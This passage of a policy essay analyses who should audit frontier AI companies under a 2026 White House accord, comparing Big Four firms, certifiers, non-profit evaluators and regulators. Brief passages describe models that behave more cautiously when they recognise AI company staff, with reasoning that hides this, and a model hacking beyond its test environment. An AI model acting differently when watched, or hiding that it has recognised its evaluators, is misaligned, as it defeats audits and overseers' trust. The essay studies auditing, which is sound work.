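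By the end of its first year, in about June 2027, the consortium is supposed to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners. It also has to make recommendations on data standards and the growth of the profession, and specify what information assessors need from their clients, who are often reluctant to share training data or let outsiders see the model. BCS lists none of these first-year deliverables as finished. The six US companies cannot wait for them because they have to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026.

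### Are the Big Four ready?

The UK government's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Newcomers have no clear route into the field. ICAEW heard similar accounts at its first AI assurance conference in May 2025. "There's no university course for this," said Cari Miller of the Center for Inclusive Change, a US organisation, in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025).

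Miller divides AI auditing into oversight, performance and design. Oversight means examining a company's policies and whether it follows them, which accountants are used to doing. Performance means testing statistically how accurate and robust a system is, which Miller thinks takes a data scientist. Design involves tracing how data flows through the system and finding the gaps. Assessing a cancer-detection tool also takes different knowledge from assessing recruitment software. ICAEW agrees that no one person naturally has all these skills.

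This helps the Big Four to some extent, since they already employ lawyers, data scientists and specialists in most industries. Gareth James, a partner at EY, told the conference that people who assure AI should have both used such systems and helped to build them. EY gives its staff that experience through a scheme called Client Zero, in which the firm tries out AI on its own systems before offering it to clients. The experience is useful, but the self-review problem returns if EY sells a client a system its staff helped to build and then gives an opinion on it.

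In June 2025 EY's Pragasen Morgan told Kissin that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance on an AI model, because of the liability and because models change.

Liability is a serious obstacle to auditing AI because a single fault in a model can affect many decisions. A firm that wrongly approved a lending model could face claims over thousands of loans. Those claims might far exceed the audit fee, and the firm would struggle to estimate them because it has little experience with claims of this kind.

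It is hard to know how long an audit opinion on an AI model will stay true, because the model's behaviour can change. A financial audit covers a year that has ended, but people who rely on a model want to know what it will do next month. A firm could limit its opinion to a named version and a fixed period, but the opinion would be much less useful once the vendor updated the model.

Variable behaviour also limits what testing can prove. If a firm runs 900 independent tests that resemble real use and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 300. A chatbot that handles a million conversations a year could still fail in more than 3,000 of them. Tests that deliberately attack a system may find more faults than ordinary use would, but they don't show how often it would fail in ordinary use.

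Morgan was talking about "complete" assurance, though, which financial auditors don't provide either. They give reasonable assurance, which leaves some risk that they have missed a material error. A more realistic goal is a dated opinion on whether one version of a model meets narrow criteria, and his objections do not rule that out.

EY's later statements fit with his caution. Two months after the interview, EY and the accountancy body ACCA published a paper in which they complained of ambiguous terms, too few qualified providers, and technical standards that could not keep up with AI. CAalley's *EY and ACCA urge stronger AI checks to bridge trust gaps* (2025) reports that the paper separates assessments of governance, compliance with rules, and performance. Most services the Big Four have launched since then belong to the first two groups. PwC UK gives opinions on controls, and PwC Canada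 certifies management systems. The AICPA's joint offering includes tests of an agent's behaviour, but AIUC runs them, not the accountants. None of these services offers complete assurance of a model, so Morgan's judgement still describes the market fairly well.

### KPMG's withdrawn report

In October 2025, KPMG International published its annual customer experience report, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, which included case studies of organisations supposedly using AI agents. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that the descriptions of their AI were wrong. KPMG removed the report in June 2026 and began an investigation.

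GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false references, had checked all 45 citations. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that five pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or false details but seemed to match a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero suspects the authors used an AI referencing tool.

GPTZero compared KPMG's claims with the 33 sources it could match, and judged that 12 supported what KPMG had written, seven did so partly and 14 did not. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, but the press release does not mention AI. These mismatches are more damaging than a garbled title, which is a fairly minor fault if the source exists and supports the claim. GPTZero has a product to promote, but the denials from the named organisations don't depend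 on its software.

The report was promotional, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* describes it as designed to sell clients on adopting AI. No KPMG partner signed an opinion on it, and the firm's rules for gathering and reviewing assurance evidence did not apply. It therefore cannot show that KPMG's auditors do bad work. It also does not discredit the ISO 42001 certificate, which the US firm received a month after KPMG International published the report.

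KPMG's failure to check the sources in its report on AI is some evidence against its fitness to audit AI. Checking that a source supports a claim is one of the most basic things an auditor does, and AI is the subject on which KPMG wants clients to trust its judgement. The report stayed online for about eight months until outsiders exposed the errors. But the episode gives a buyer little reason to prefer another Big Four firm, since GPTZero says it has also found invented citations in research by Deloitte and EY.

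## Who should audit the leading AI companies, and under what rules?

Six companies promised to hire an external auditor under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already named outside evaluators for their most advanced AI models, and none of these evaluators is a Big Four firm.

### What the companies agreed to do

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. It covers frontier models, the most capable ones in development or use. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

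- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

Listed companies already organise their financial reporting in much this way. Managers run the controls, internal and external auditors test them, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. The similarity helps the Big Four, who know the system well. But an AI company's controls have to catch things like a model hacking systems outside its test environment, and an auditor needs to know whether the monitoring would detect that.

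The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text leaves open the possibility of later regulation.

The plan had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December they are due to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a first board committee review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

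The order of these dates is awkward, because a company can choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for its controls, which it writes itself. The auditor's job is also unclear. The Accord calls for an assessment of the controls, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the auditor will "monitor model safety". An annual opinion on the controls would provide that assessment but would hardly count as monitoring.

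Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the Accord and names three evaluators: METR (a non-profit that tests frontier models), SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so these organisations may satisfy it.

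Duggan, a partner in EY's risk consulting practice, wrote *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026) for company directors. If a signatory hired EY to design its board's oversight, EY would be a poor choice to assess that oversight.

### The missing rules for auditors

Avani Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified KPMG's AI management system. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, tests what it is shown and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as approval of the whole system. The evaluator may also have helped design the controls it tested.

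Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, published methods, and independent review of the assessors' work. She also warns against audits that smaller developers can't afford. She doesn't name the Big Four, but the example of the evaluator that helped design the controls applies to them by analogy.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the Accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless ones from undercutting those who do the work properly. This is a real danger when the client chooses the auditor, because a quick, lenient audit is cheaper to produce and more pleasant for the client.

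Schellman and A-LIGN's complaint about the Accord is accurate, although both sell audits that compete with the Big Four's and would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. Desai's article discloses that Schellman provides such services.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much closer scrutiny in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, before the Accord. He suggested that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes Amodei comparing the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

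Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best reasons for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A model can do harm inside the company long before that, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which testing the model does not cover. Apollo says late testing could not have caught the recent incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this as one of OpenAI's chosen assessors, but the argument holds whoever does the work.

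Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view "extremely naive". In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that auditors who get a desk and go to the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were discussing embedded evaluators in general, but a Big Four team that spent years inside one AI company would face the same pressure, along with pressure from the firm's other business.

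They also object to redaction. Anthropic lets its evaluators publish, but it can remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. It says it cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game", and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

An early test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. They still have to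 trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Financial auditors do not publish their working papers either, but a regulator can inspect them. Nobody has comparable power over METR's work at Anthropic.

The comparison with bank supervisors fails for the same reason. A supervisor works for a regulator that has legal authority over the bank. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

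### Accenture as a test case

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses install AI and, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

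Accenture therefore has much the same conflict as KPMG, which develops products with Anthropic. Accenture was the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen's group until the two separated in 2000, shortly before Enron collapsed. It is no longer part of an accounting group, so the accountants' independence rules do not bind it as they would KPMG.

Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic's business. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion. But the partners who built their careers on the relationship might be less willing to lose it, and a damaging report would also hurt a product that Accenture uses and installs for clients.

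Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It will pay Accenture directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. It concedes that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Technical skill | Access | Independence | Liability |
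|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Strong on controls and evidence, less proven on frontier models | Set by contract | Formal rules, but extensive business with AI companies | Can pay large claims, which makes them cautious |
| Specialist certifiers, such as Schellman | Strong on security controls and management systems | Set by contract | Less consulting, but reliant on clients' fees | Smaller resources, and an accreditation to lose |
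| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | Strongest on frontier models | Similar to an employee's at Anthropic, but revocable | Little or no income from clients, but close social ties | Few assets |
| Government bodies | Strong on security threats, varied elsewhere | Voluntary in the US | No fees, but subject to political pressure | Usually hard to sue |

The Big Four's independence problem is worse for these six companies than for an ordinary client. KPMG works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to its 470,000 staff. EY audits the accounts of Meta and Google's parent company. That work restricts what else EY can sell them, so EY may be less conflicted than a rival with a consulting contract, though it has large audit fees to protect.

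Non-profits have a different problem, which is their social ties to AI companies. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and it says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. But it also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the accountants' rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so those ties are likely to grow.

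Not all of the newer evaluators are non-profits. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, is a start-up in which Anthropic invested in 2025, so a rival of OpenAI has a stake in a company that assesses it. OpenAI's protocols go further than the Accord by covering disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Even under better rules, any of these auditors could pass a model that behaves well mainly because it is being audited. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who they were told was asking, and found that their behaviour changed. The average effect was small, but models were more cautious with users identified as AI company staff. Newer models' written reasoning no longer reveals that they have recognised someone.

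The Big Four's clearest advantage is their ability to pay if they are held liable. Someone who relied on a negligent opinion might recover substantial damages from a large firm, whereas METR's $71 million, which it needs for research, would cover little of the harm from a serious AI accident. But the risk of being sued may also lead a large firm to give a narrow opinion with so many exclusions that it can hardly be wrong.

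Governments could avoid the fee, and they know things about weapons and cyberattacks that private auditors do not. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reported in June that OpenAI would comply with a voluntary executive order on these government reviews. However, a review before release would miss the earlier problems that worry Apollo. A government that wants its AI industry to win also has a reason to be lenient.

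### Rules that would reduce the conflicts

Big Four firms already audit powerful technology companies under European rules. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. EY has audited Google's and Meta's services under this rule, KPMG has audited TikTok, and Deloitte has audited LinkedIn.

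The auditor must not have sold the platform any non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. The first restriction makes the auditor less likely to review its own work, and the second removes a temptation to find problems it could then charge to fix. An auditor may not serve the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, which limits how close the two can become. Its fee may not depend on the audit's result.

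These rules are useful but leave large gaps. The ban on related services would probably not stop KPMG from auditing OpenAI's safety controls, because the supply chain platform it built for OpenAI has little to do with model safety. Article 37's general ban on conflicts of interest might prevent the audit. The audited company also still pays its auditor.

The Digital Services Act handles redaction better than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. A platform can remove confidential material from the published audit report, but it must send regulators the complete version and explain what it removed. An equivalent rule for frontier AI would let regulators check whether redacted material was confidential or only embarrassing.

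New York City has stricter rules on self-review and ties to vendors. Employers there need a recent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and the city disqualifies any auditor that helped use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies any auditor that, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

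Because there is no cooling-off period, a firm that once built or resold the tool can never audit it. If applied to frontier models, the ban on distributors would exclude much of the Big Four, and probably Accenture, from auditing their partners' models. The ban on users would go too far, because almost every competent evaluator uses the leading models.

The city's definition sets no professional qualifications and no limit on unrelated consulting fees. The law also relies on employers to commission and publish the audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their tools, so the missing reports don't prove that the others broke it. But a good definition of independence achieves little if few companies have to use it.

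Licensing would address competence and enforcement. A public body would license evaluators of frontier models, inspect their work and withdraw the licence of any that did it badly. AI companies might still pay their evaluators, but an evaluator that wrote a lenient report to please one client would risk losing its licence and, with it, all its other clients. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023) proposed a version in which governments license private regulators and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them.

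The bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress in 2026 would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Waiting to require licences is defensible, for reasons much like the UK government's for not accrediting whole firms yet, but without licensing, an AI company can still hire the evaluator it likes best.

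### Taking payment away from the client

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, much as the AI companies will.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test another system over two years. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

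Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny airborne particles such as soot), when the true figure was 59%. Across pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant complying with the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so better hiring does not fully explain the improvement.

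The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants. They apparently cut their pollution once they could no longer count on a favorable report.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the studies of consulting fees because random assignment rules out the possibility that worse companies chose different auditors. It does not show how much each change contributed, since the new system introduced most of them together. It also tested the effect of who pays for the audit, not whether the auditor sells consulting, so it can't settle whether the Big Four should give up their AI advisory work.

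The payment system could be applied to AI with few changes. The six companies could pay into a fund run by an independent body, which would choose the evaluators and set their fees in advance. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model. This would expose invented or careless results, though both teams could still be misled by a model that behaves better during testing.

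Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had many auditors who could do roughly the same job. If only five organisations could evaluate a frontier model and three had ties to its developer, two would be left to draw from. Evaluators need time to understand a company's systems, so frequent reassignment would waste what they had learned. Companies would also have to reveal their most valuable secrets to an organisation they did not choose.

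The Gujarat auditors also had a legal pollution limit and an instrument to measure against it, while AI evaluators often have neither. The state regulator could order a badly polluting plant to close, but under the Accord an unfavorable report goes to a committee of the company's own board.
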